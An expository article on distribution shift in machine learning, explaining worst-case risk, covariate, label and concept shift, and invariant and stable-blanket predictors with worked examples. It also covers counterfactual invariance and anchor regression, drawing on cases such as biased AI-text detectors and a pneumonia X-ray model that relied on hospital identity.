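# Distributionally robust and invariant classifiers under shift in user populations

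## How a new user population changes a classifier's errors

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements of a case to assign it to a class, such as spam or not spam, ill or healthy. Developers fit the rule to past cases whose class they know. The people who later use the system often differ from the people behind those cases, and the rule can then go wrong far more often than it did in testing. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. Researchers address it with two related kinds of method. Distributionally robust methods minimise the error in the worst of a stated range of populations. Invariant methods keep only the relations between measurements and class that hold in every population in the range.

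Software for detecting AI-written text is a well-documented case of the problem. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. Humans had written all the essays, but on average the detectors wrongly labeled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

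The likely cause of these false positives is low perplexity, which means that a language model assigns a high probability to the words of a text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, but so does prose by people writing in a second language with a smaller vocabulary. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. So even if predictable wording is a good sign of machine text among native speakers, it can be a poor one among other writers.

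The comparison is small, and TOEFL candidates and American schoolchildren also write about different things for different readers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) warn in *Style as a Confound* that a gap between two groups of writers mixes the effect of language with those of topic, field and purpose. A second experiment by Liang and colleagues partly addresses this problem. They had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the average rate of false alarms rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. The simplified essays were arguably no longer wholly human, but rewriting by ChatGPT alone can't explain the rise, because false alarms on the TOEFL essays fell to 11.77% when ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary.

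Detectors have changed unevenly since 2023. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, and false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0% across detectors. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports a median false-positive rate over six experiments of 55.7% for non-native students and 3.2% for native speakers. The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), though this is a vendor's finding about the kind of product it sells. Some detectors evidently avoid the problem, but a good score on native speakers' essays doesn't show which ones do.

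### The vocabulary of the problem

The features X are the measurements the classifier receives, such as the perplexity of a text or the age of a patient, and the label Y is the class it should predict. A classifier is a function f that turns X into a guess at Y. A loss is a number that measures how bad a guess is, and the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The classifier's risk is its expected loss, which for this simplest loss is its error rate.

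A classifier's risk is always defined for a particular environment, meaning one distribution of features and labels, such as that of one hospital, country or year. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries. These are the observed environments, part of a much larger set that the classifier may encounter, such as all the countries in the world. Clinical researchers similarly distinguish a development population from a target population. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that builds a model of cardiovascular disease on adults admitted to hospitals in Manchester. The team might then want to use the model in every UK hospital, a population that includes the Manchester patients, or in primary care, a population that doesn't.

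If R_e(f) is the risk of classifier f in environment e, the worst-case risk over a set F of environments is the largest of these numbers:

worst-case risk of f over F = max R_e(f), for e in F

If F contains only the two groups of essay writers, the average detector above has a worst-case risk of 61%, however few of the essays come from TOEFL candidates. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, instead minimises the average loss on the pooled training data. If 95 essays in 100 came from American pupils, the average error would be about 8%, and the detector would look fairly accurate.

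To judge which environments could arise, one needs an account of what produces them. A structural causal model provides this with a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) defines A as a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B while all else stays constant. In the paper's example, sunlight damages skin cells and the damage leads to skin cancer, so the model has one equation for the damage and one for the cancer.

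An ordinary statistical model is not enough here. Jakobsen (2021) explains why in *Causality and Generalizability*, using the regression Y = γX + ε. The formula specifies how X and Y vary together, but not how Y would change if someone raised X, because that depends on whether X causes Y. Interpreting the formula causally requires an extra assumption that observational data alone can't confirm.

An intervention changes how one variable is generated and leaves the other equations as they are. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanners intervenes on the images without changing how ill its patients are. The intervention set contains all the interventions a developer wants to protect against, and each one produces one environment. An upstream variable influences the features or the label but is not influenced by them. For example, the country where a writer went to school affects the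 vocabulary in her essays, but not the reverse. The most important upstream variable here is the population a user belongs to.

### Three things that can change

One can split the joint distribution of features and label in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes, and most of the literature does likewise.

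Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a model trained on younger patients starts to receive older ones, but a 70-year-old with given symptoms is exactly as likely to be ill as a 70-year-old with those symptoms in the training data. The shift is harmless in principle, because the right prediction for each patient hasn't changed. According to Castro and colleagues, this holds only if the model is flexible enough to fit both old and young patients and the training data include some old patients.

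The base rate, the share of cases that have the label, can also change. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common in one town than in another but causes the same symptoms in both. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a classifier on data from three sources, in which 36 of 78, 27 of 103 and 447 of 449 cases were malignant. The age mix also differed, so this was not a pure case of label shift.

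The relation between features and label can also change, so that the same measurements should receive a different label. This is called concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) mentions the change in the clinical criteria for sepsis from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. A patient whose measurements stayed the same could have sepsis under only one of the two definitions.

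The three kinds of shift are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A change in the base rate alone will usually alter P(Y | X) as well, by Bayes' rule, and deployed systems tend to meet several changes at once. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed a commercial sepsis model at four US health systems, where between 2.2% and 7.1% of patient encounters involved sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. Some of that difference may come from each system having tuned the model to its own past patients, but staff who moved between the two would still have to interpret the same score differently.

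### One upstream variable, three changes

A small causal graph shows how all this can have a single source. Let E be the population, A the patient's age group, Y whether the patient has pneumonia, and S whether staff took the chest X-ray with a portable machine. A classifier predicts Y from A and S.

```
          E
        / | \
       v  v  v
       A→ Y→ S
```

Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and the graph stands for three equations:

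A = f_A(E, noise)
Y = f_Y(A, E, noise)
S = f_S(Y, E, noise)

The arrow from E to A means that the age mix can differ between populations. Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones have pneumonia in every population. If 30% of the patients in the first population are older, the base rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. If 60% are older in the second, it is 22%. The change of population alters both the mix of features and the base rate through this one arrow, without changing the relation between age and pneumonia.

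Adding an arrow from E to Y lets the graph represent a vaccination campaign that halves the risk at every age in the second population. The base rate there falls from 22% to 11%, and the same age now predicts a different risk in each population.

The arrow from E to S is the dangerous one. In the first hospital, staff use portable X-ray machines only for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a portable X-ray is strong evidence of pneumonia. The second hospital uses portable machines for everybody, so the type of machine doesn't help predict pneumonia there. This would be true even if the two hospitals' patients had the same ages and health.

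*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats environments as versions of one causal graph in which certain mechanisms differ. If the mechanism behind a variable changes arbitrarily, so does the variable's distribution given its direct causes. Distributions from unchanged mechanisms stay the same. A developer can therefore use the graph to see which relations can break, which a purely statistical description may not show. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data to correct for it, but this improves performance little. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

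### Two features, one of them unstable

The following example is simple enough to solve by hand. The label Y is 0 or 1, each half the time. Feature X1 agrees with Y 80% of the time in every population. Feature X2 agrees with Y at a rate q that the population sets, and q is 90% in the training data. Given Y, the two features are independent. As a structural causal model:

Y = a fair coin toss
X1 = Y, flipped with probability 0.2
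X2 = Y, flipped with probability 1 − q

A new population is an intervention on X2 that changes q and leaves the first two equations alone.

What does ordinary training do with this? The only interesting cases are those in which the features disagree. Take X1 = 0 and X2 = 1. In the training population,

P(Y = 1, X1 = 0, X2 = 1) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09
P(Y = 0, X1 = 0, X2 = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04

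so the better guess is 1, the value of X2. The same sum for the other combinations gives this table, whose last two columns describe a population in which X2 agrees with Y only 10% of the time.

| X1 | X2 | Share of cases, q = 90% | Chance that Y = 1, q = 90% | Share of cases, q = 10% | Chance that Y = 1, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97.3% | 13% | 30.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 69.2% | 37% | 2.7% |
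| 1 | 0 | 13% | 30.8% | 37% | 97.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 2.7% | 13% | 69.2% |

In the training population, the best guess equals X2 in every row. X1 changes the classifier's confidence but never its answer. A rule that follows X2 has an error of 10%, the lowest possible in this population, compared with 20% for a rule that follows X1. With enough data, ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that follows X2.

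In the population where q is 10%, the same classifier is wrong 90% of the time. When both features equal 1, it still assigns a 97% chance to Y being 1, but the true chance is 31%. A test on fresh cases from the training population would not have revealed this problem, because the error there is 10%.

Routine monitoring might also miss the change, because in both populations the base rate is one half and each feature on its own equals 1 half the time. Only someone who looked at the features together would notice that they match in 74% of cases in the old population and 26% in the new one. The relation between X2 and the label Y has changed, so X2 is an unstable feature. X1 is an invariant feature because the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in every population considered.

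A study of chest X-rays has the same structure as the exaggerated example with a 90% error rate. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training sites and 0.815 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

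Here, X2 was the hospital. A separate network could identify the site from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy for the two training sites, and a trivial rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. To check whether this was the cause, Zech and colleagues drew training samples that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two sites. A stronger link between hospital and pneumonia raised the network's AUC on images from the training sites and lowered it on images from Indiana. With 5% pneumonia at each training site, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732, respectively. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, they were 0.899 and 0.641.

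The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the external figures are rough, and Mount Sinai's labels counted possible pneumonia more liberally than the others. Performance fell significantly at the new hospital in only three of five comparisons. Still, the results of the experiment with resampled data are hard to explain in any other way.

### Which populations to prepare for

A rule that follows X2 has an error of 1 − q, which is about 10% if q stays near 90% but rises to 90% if q falls to 10%. The rule itself doesn't tell us which will happen. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over a stated set of distributions, but someone must first decide which distributions, and so which values of q, the set includes. Allowing every possible distribution doesn't solve this problem. Castro and colleagues point out that without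 any assumptions about how the new data may differ, performance could be arbitrarily poor, so learning from the training data is arguably pointless.

Researchers take four views on this choice. Some want protection against any value of q, so they would have the classifier use only invariant features. Others expect q to move a limited distance from 90% and guard against shifts of that size. A third view is that q may already differ between groups of users in the training data, so the classifier should be trained to protect whichever group it serves worst. Still others think ordinary training on enough varied data will suffice, because new populations are seldom very different from those already seen. Even before they consider methods, these researchers disagree about which populations a classifier should be prepared for.

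## The view that a classifier should use only invariant features

Nobody can know what q will be in every future population. In the two-feature example, however, one classifier protects against all values of q at once, and a short argument shows that no other classifier protects as well.

In the population where q is 50%, X2 is a coin toss unrelated to Y, so all the information about Y comes from X1, which is wrong 20% of the time. No classifier can therefore have an error below 20% in this population. A classifier's worst-case risk is at least as large as its risk in any single population, so every classifier has a worst-case risk of at least 20%.

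The rule that follows X1 has an error of 20% when q is 50%. It also has an error of 20% at every other value of q, because it never looks at X2. Its worst-case risk is therefore exactly 20%, the lowest possible. For any classifier f,

max R_q(f) over all q ≥ R_50%(f) ≥ 20% = max R_q(X1 rule) over all q

Any other rule must differ from X1 for some combination of features, which raises its error at q = 50% above 20%. So the X1 rule is the only solution.

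The intervention set doesn't have to include the population with q = 50%. Suppose it contains only q = 10% and q = 90%. A classifier's error changes linearly with q, so its errors in these two populations average to its error at q = 50%, which is at least 20%. At least one of the two errors must then be 20% or more. A developer who fears that X2 may be as misleading in some populations as it is helpful in others therefore already has a reason to drop it.

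### What the general theorems assume

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that some set S of features is invariant across the training populations and the new one, and that Y is a linear function of the features in S plus independent noise (they drop linearity in an appendix). Under these assumptions, the best predictor from S has the smallest worst-case squared error over all distributions in which Y depends on S in the same way as in training.

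Training data can provide some evidence that S is invariant across the training populations, but they can't show that it will remain invariant in an unseen population. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concede that assuming it will is a strong assumption, but they believe that nothing of interest can be proved about an unseen population without an assumption of this type.

The proof generalises the step with q = 50%. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives a version that also covers classifiers that output probabilities. Randomly shuffling the features outside S among the cases in any population in the family leaves the relation between Y and S unchanged, so the shuffled population also belongs to the family. The features outside S are now pure noise, so no predictor can gain by using them. The predictor that uses only S has the same risk before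 and after the shuffle, so every other predictor has a worst-case risk at least as large.

This theorem applies to each invariant set separately, and the family of populations changes with the set. In the two-feature example, the empty set is also invariant, because Y equals 1 half the time in every population. A classifier that ignores both features and always predicts 50% is worst-case optimal over all populations with a base rate of one half, because X1 carries no information about Y in some of them. That doesn't justify using it if nothing ever disturbs X1. To choose between invariant sets, a developer needs to know which interventions can happen.

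A line of work that includes *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) derives the set of possible distributions from interventions in a structural causal model. Its best-known result is that the predictor that uses the direct causes of Y has the smallest worst-case risk over all possible interventions, of any strength, on variables other than Y. The result requires the developer to observe all the relevant causes.

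In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) ask what remains true when some causes are hidden and the intervention set is smaller. In their model, Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ, which has mean zero, is everything else that affects Y. A hidden variable H may influence both X and ξ. For example, X could be a person's daily dose of a vitamin, Y a fitness score and H income. If richer people take more vitamins and are also fitter for other reasons, the dose predicts fitness better than it would through its own effect alone.

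For any predictor g and any intervention i on X, the mean squared error splits into three terms:

E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2 E_i[ξ (f(X) − g(X))]

If g is the causal function f, the first and third terms are zero and the error is Var(ξ) in every population. Another predictor can beat f only if the third term is negative enough, which requires using the hidden link between X and ξ. Suppose that in one population a trial assigns vitamin doses by lottery. Income no longer affects the dose, so the third term is zero and any g has an error of at least Var(ξ). If the set includes even one such intervention, f is worst-case optimal, whatever else the set contains.

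For linear predictors, even the lottery is unnecessary if interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction. Any difference between the slopes of g and f then multiplies ever larger values of X, so the error of g grows without bound and f is the only solution.

Both results of Christiansen and colleagues assume that no intervention changes the equation for Y. They also describe the best predictor for someone who already knows the causal function f. Estimating f is a separate problem, and it gets harder if the new population has feature values outside the range of the training data, because the developer must then assume something about how f behaves there.

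### Direct causes, stable effects and the stable blanket

Direct causes are invariant under interventions that change equations other than the one for Y. The equation for Y takes the direct causes and independent noise as its inputs, so these interventions can change how often the direct causes take particular values, but not the distribution of Y given those values. In the X-ray example without the vaccination campaign, 10% of younger and 30% of older patients have pneumonia in every hospital, whatever the age mix and whatever machines the staff use.

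A classifier with invariant features can still predict less accurately in one population than in another. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, counted as 0 or 1. A forecast of 10% for younger patients has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and a forecast of 30% for older patients has one of 0.21. The average is 0.126 where 30% of patients are older and 0.162 where 60% are. The second average is worse because older patients are harder to predict, even though the forecasts are the best that age allows in both populations.

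Direct causes can also stop being invariant if the developer doesn't observe all of them. In the vitamin example, fitness at a given dose depends on who takes that dose, so a lottery changes the distribution of Y given X even though it doesn't change f.

Effects of the label can be invariant too. In the two-feature example, X1 is an effect of Y, because it is defined as "Y, flipped with probability 0.2". By Bayes' rule, the probability of Y given X1 depends on the base rate and on how Y produces X1. Neither changes between populations, so X1 is invariant. It would not be if the base rate changed. If only 10% of cases had Y = 1, then X1 = 1 would imply a 31% chance that Y is 1, instead of 80%. But if the base rate changed only because the age mix did, a classifier that used both age and X1 would be invariant again.

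This suggests combining the direct causes with the stable effects. Kühne and colleagues study one such set, the stable blanket, a concept from earlier work by Pfister and colleagues. It consists of the direct causes of Y, the stable direct effects of Y and the other direct causes of those effects. A direct effect is stable if no intervention targets it or any other direct effect of Y upstream of it.

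Extending the X-ray example shows which features a classifier should use under this view and which it should exclude. Suppose pneumonia raises a blood marker, the marker's reading also depends on the brand of laboratory kit, and portable X-ray machines produce blurrier images.

| Variable | Role | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | Direct cause of pneumonia | Yes |
| Blood marker | Effect that works the same way everywhere | Yes |
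| Laboratory kit | Another direct cause of the blood marker | Yes |
| Portable machine | Effect that each hospital controls | No |
| Image sharpness | Effect of the portable machine | No |

The brand of kit doesn't predict pneumonia by itself, but it helps the classifier interpret the blood marker. Image sharpness must be left out because the classifier could use it to infer the type of machine, and so rely on the unstable relation.

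Stable effects can improve predictions a lot. In one simulation by Kühne and colleagues, a numerical label Y has two direct causes, and it has one stable effect and one manipulated effect. A further variable lies downstream of the manipulated effect. The paper's equations imply that the best predictor using only the two causes has a mean squared error of 0.16 in every population. Adding the stable effect lowers the error to about 0.083.

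Kühne and colleagues prove that this ranking is general. Among predictors that don't use manipulated effects of Y or anything downstream of them, the one that uses the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every possible population. The result holds for losses that reward accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score.

### When the stable blanket is the best choice

A predictor that does use the excluded variables might still have a smaller worst-case risk. Kühne and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out:

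- Every direct effect of Y that lies downstream of a manipulated effect is itself open to manipulation.
- For every population in the set, the set also contains a version of it in which pure noise replaces all the manipulated effects and the other equations stay as they are.

The X-ray example satisfies the first condition because pneumonia affects image sharpness only through the choice of machine. It satisfies the second if the developer wants the classifier to be robust at any hospital that assigns portable machines at random, whatever the age mix of its patients.

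The proof works like the coin-toss argument. Each population e in the set has a noisy version e', also in the set, where the excluded variables carry no information about Y beyond what the others provide. No predictor has a lower risk in e' than the one based on the stable blanket. That predictor has the same risk in e and e' because the noise doesn't affect any variable it uses, so every other predictor's risk in e' is at least as high as the stable blanket predictor's risk in e. Since this is true for every e, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the one based on the stable blanket.

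Unlike the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, this result fixes the set of populations before anyone chooses the features. It allows the intervention to depend on the classifier, because the paper is about users who respond strategically to predictions. But it requires that the developer know the causal graph and that no intervention act directly on Y.

The first condition matters, as an example from the paper shows. Let Y be whether a patient is ill, with probability one half. A clinic has two test kits, and D is 0 or 1 depending on which one it uses. The test result T always equals Y with kit 0. With kit 1, it is wrong with probability p, which is less than one half. Clinics differ in how they choose the kit, and the choice may depend on whether the patient is ill. (The kits are an illustration; the paper states the example in symbols.)

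Here D is a manipulated effect of Y, and T is a direct effect of Y that lies downstream of D. Nobody manipulates T itself, so the first condition fails. The stable blanket excludes both variables, so it is empty, and the resulting classifier gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill. Its Brier risk is (1/2)² = 1/4 in every population.

Almost anyone would do better by reading the test. Consider a classifier that trusts kit 0 completely and treats kit 1 as correct with probability 1 − p:

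| Kit D | Result T | Predicted chance of illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − p |

With kit 0, the squared error is always zero. With kit 1, the result is right with probability 1 − p, and the forecast then misses by p. With probability p the result is wrong and the forecast misses by 1 − p. The expected squared error with kit 1 is therefore

(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

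The overall risk is this number times the share of patients tested with kit 1, so it is at most p(1 − p) in every population. If kit 1 is wrong 10% of the time, the risk is at most 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket.

T and D are not invariant features because the best prediction from them can differ between clinics. If one clinic uses kit 1 only on patients who are ill, the choice of kit indicates illness, but it is uninformative in a clinic that picks kits at random. The classifier in the table avoids this problem by ignoring what the choice of kit indicates about illness and using only each kit's known reliability. Requiring the best prediction to be identical everywhere is stricter than requiring a good prediction everywhere, and here the stricter requirement rules out using any of the information in the test.

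Keeping such variables can, however, increase the worst-case error. Kühne and colleagues construct another example with the same graph, in which Y can be −1, 0 or 1. A predictor that uses the downstream variable in a similar way has a mean squared error of 0.25 in the training population and 0.75 in the worst population, while the stable blanket's error is 0.67 in both. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that a predictor using all the stable information can have a larger worst-case risk than one using less of it. The paper's remedy is to estimate the worst-case risk for each subset of the stable features and choose the subset with the lowest.

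The graph alone therefore doesn't determine which features are best. For squared error, Kühne and colleagues show that every graph that violates the first condition is compatible with some equations under which another predictor beats the stable blanket. Each of these graphs is also compatible with equations under which the stable blanket is optimal.

Even the causal graph can be hard to get right. Kühne and colleagues ran an experiment with a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose makers publish part of its causal graph. A natural reading of that graph implied that certain sensor readings were independent given the colour settings of the lamp, but statistical tests rejected this in most training environments. A hidden influence on the sensors, such as background light, might explain this. If so, the stable blanket contains two sensor readings as well as the lamp settings, and a predictor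 that included those readings did have a lower error. The makers had warned that a missing arrow in their graph didn't prove the absence of an effect, and few hospitals or websites are documented as well as the tunnel.

### Labels that cause the features

Many classifiers don't have separate features to keep or drop. In a film review, the same words express the writer's opinion and reveal the film's genre. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore define a classifier as invariant if each prediction would stay the same when some irrelevant aspect of the text was changed.

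Let Z be the aspect that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z'

For example, a detector of AI-written text would be counterfactually invariant to a writer's first language if it gave her essay the score it would have given had she grown up speaking English. Developers can test for some failures by editing texts. In one of the paper's examples, a model's predicted star rating changes when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant", because one actor suggests comedy and the other romance.

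Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written text, so researchers cannot check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions on ordinary data that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. The correct condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

In the film example, the label comes first because the writer's opinion of the film shapes the review. The predictor's output must then be independent of genre given the true rating, meaning that among reviews with the same number of stars, the scores must have the same distribution for comedies as for romances. The scores may still differ between genres overall, because people may like one genre more.

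Now suppose that the label Y is the number of users who mark a product review as helpful, and Z is whether the review is positive. Here the text causes the label. Books may get both kinder reviews and more helpful votes than other products, which would link Z and Y through a common cause. The classifier's output must then be independent of Z overall, without holding Y fixed. Holding Y fixed would create a link between Z and the parts of the text that Z doesn't influence, because two unrelated causes of the same outcome become related among cases that share that outcome.

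The link between Z and Y may also come from how someone selected the data, for instance by keeping only products with many reviews. If the text causes the label and the link is purely spurious, the correct condition is again independence given Y. Veitch and colleagues call the link purely spurious when the part of the text that Z doesn't influence is enough to predict Y once Z is known.

Using the wrong condition can cause many errors. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of comedy and horror reviews, and that 70% of the comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews are positive. A perfect classifier satisfies the condition for film reviews, because its output depends only on the true label. It violates the other condition, because it labels 70% of comedy reviews positive but only 40% of horror reviews. A classifier that labeled the same share of each genre positive would misjudge at least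 15% of all reviews.

Veitch and colleagues train the model with a penalty for violating the chosen condition. The penalty measures how much the distribution of the model's outputs differs between values of Z, either within each label or overall. This doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because the conditions apply to whole distributions. A model can satisfy them and still change its answer for individual texts when Z changes.

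Veitch and colleagues study how counterfactually invariant predictors perform in a new population when only the non-causal link between Y and Z changes, while the causal relations and the base rate stay the same. If the label causes the text, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk among such predictors in the new population. If the text causes the label, this result requires the link to be purely spurious. When the link comes from a common cause, the text and that cause must also contribute separately and additively to Y.

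If Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, independence overall matches the fairness definition known as demographic parity, and independence given the label matches equalised odds. Equalised odds is the relevant definition for the essay detectors, because whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a cause of its wording. A detector that was counterfactually invariant to first language would have the same false-positive rate on essays by native and non-native writers. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had very unequal rates.

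### When the lost accuracy buys protection

Invariant features are often worse predictors in the training population, and Christiansen and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that causal methods are too conservative. In the two-feature example, using the X1 rule lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points at q = 90% and raises it only in populations where q is below 80%.

The X1 rule can also be the better choice for a developer who cares about average error. Suppose that the relation is reversed in a share s of new populations, so that q is 10% in those and 90% in the rest. The X2 rule then has an average error of 10% + 80% × s, which exceeds the X1 rule's 20% if s is more than one eighth.

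Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove something similar for a linear model with an unstable feature Z = γY + noise, where each population has its own randomly drawn γ. If γ has mean zero, the invariant predictor has a lower expected error in new populations than a regression fitted to the pooled data with all the features. If the mean isn't zero, the same is true once γ varies enough.

Even a small shift can erase the advantage of using every variable. In the simulation with two causes and a stable effect, a predictor that uses every variable has a mean squared error of about 0.016 before any intervention, a fifth of the stable blanket's 0.083. By the paper's equations, this advantage disappears if the manipulated effect shifts by a constant 0.45, about a seventh of that variable's standard deviation. The predictor is this sensitive because it relies so heavily on the manipulated effect, its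 best feature.

The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows the same trade-off in real data. A strong link between hospital and pneumonia in the training sample improved the network's performance at the training hospitals and worsened it in Indiana. A company that sells the network to other hospitals therefore has reason to prefer a version trained without the link, but a hospital that will use it only on its own patients, with its own machines and practices, has little reason to do so.

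The argument for invariance is strongest when the developer can't say which interventions are possible. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor designed for a particular set of interventions has a worst-case risk no larger than that of the causal function if the actual interventions belong to that set. If they don't, it can do worse than the causal function. In one linear model where interventions change how a hidden variable affects X, predictions with any slope other than the causal one can be arbitrarily bad under some version of the model that fits the training data equally well.

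The argument for using only invariant features is weaker when the developer has labelled data from the new population. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that such a developer may not want to discard the other features, because the developer can learn from the data how they relate to the label in that population. With unlimited labelled data from the new population, no method can beat training on that population alone.

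The argument is also weaker if unstable features can change only a little. If q might fall to 85% but no further, the X2 rule has a worst-case error of 15%. The X1 rule would still have an error of 20% everywhere, so using it would mean accepting more errors to guard against populations that never occur.

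## The view that it should guard against shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, regard limited shifts, such as a q that never falls below 85%, as the normal case. They write that perturbations in practice are "seldom arbitrarily large", so a predictor built to withstand arbitrarily large ones gives up accuracy on the training population and on populations that differ moderately from it. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, make the same criticism of causal methods.

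Both groups still want some protection, because the error of ordinary training can grow without limit as the population changes. They propose that the developer decide how large a change to prepare for, and then let the classifier rely on each unstable feature as much as a change of that size allows.

### How much weight an unstable feature deserves

Suppose the developer of the two-feature classifier expects X2 to agree with Y at least a fraction l of the time, where l is at least one half. The developer scores the classifier's probabilities by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A 90% forecast has a loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

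It helps to write forecasts as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Let s1 be +1 if X1 equals 1 and −1 if it equals 0, and define s2 in the same way for X2. In a population where X2 agrees with Y at rate q, the correct forecast is

log-odds that Y = 1: ln(0.8/0.2) × s1 + ln(q/(1 − q)) × s2

The weight on X1 is 1.39 everywhere. The right weight on X2 depends on q, which the developer doesn't know. The robust choice is to act as if q were equal to l:

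robust weight on X2 = ln(l/(1 − l))

This is 2.20 if l is 0.9, 0.85 if l is 0.7 and 0 if l is 0.5.

To see why, first fix this classifier and let the population vary. Let L_agree be its average loss on cases where X2 agrees with Y, and L_disagree its average loss on the others. Neither number depends on q, because X1 relates to Y in the same way everywhere. The loss in population q is therefore

q × L_agree + (1 − q) × L_disagree

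Since the weight on X2 isn't negative, agreement moves the forecast towards the truth and disagreement moves it away, so L_agree is no larger than L_disagree. The loss therefore falls as q rises, so the worst permitted population is the one with q = l. This classifier gives exactly the correct forecasts in that population, so any other classifier has a higher loss there, and therefore a higher worst-case loss.

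The table gives the average log loss of three classifiers, each built for a different l.

| Built for | Weight on X2 | q = 90% | q = 70% | q = 50% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.51 |
| l = 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| l = 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is the classifier that uses only invariant features. Setting l below one half would give the same classifier, for the same reason that the X1 rule was the best protection against every value of q. Invariance is therefore the extreme case of the bounded view, in which the developer expects that X2 might become useless or worse.

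In the middle row, X2 has less weight than X1, so the classifier gives the same yes-or-no answers as the X1 rule and uses X2 only to adjust its confidence. A developer who cared only about the error rate would instead follow X1 when l is below 80% and switch to X2 when it is above.

### The anchor loss

Real data have many features, and a developer can rarely name a single rate like q that might change. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler et al.) estimates the likely kinds of shift from the differences between the training populations. It requires an anchor, an observed upstream variable such as hospital or year that records where the data vary. The developer needs the anchor only for training, so the method also works for a hospital outside the training data.

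The basic method predicts a number Y with a linear formula bX and measures squared error. The residual is the error Y − bX. One can split it into the average residual in the patient's hospital and the remainder, which varies between patients of the same hospital. If all variables have mean zero in the pooled data, the anchor loss is

E[(residual − hospital average)²] + γ × E[(hospital average)²]

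With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that all patients of a hospital share. Such errors suggest that the formula depends on something that differs between hospitals.

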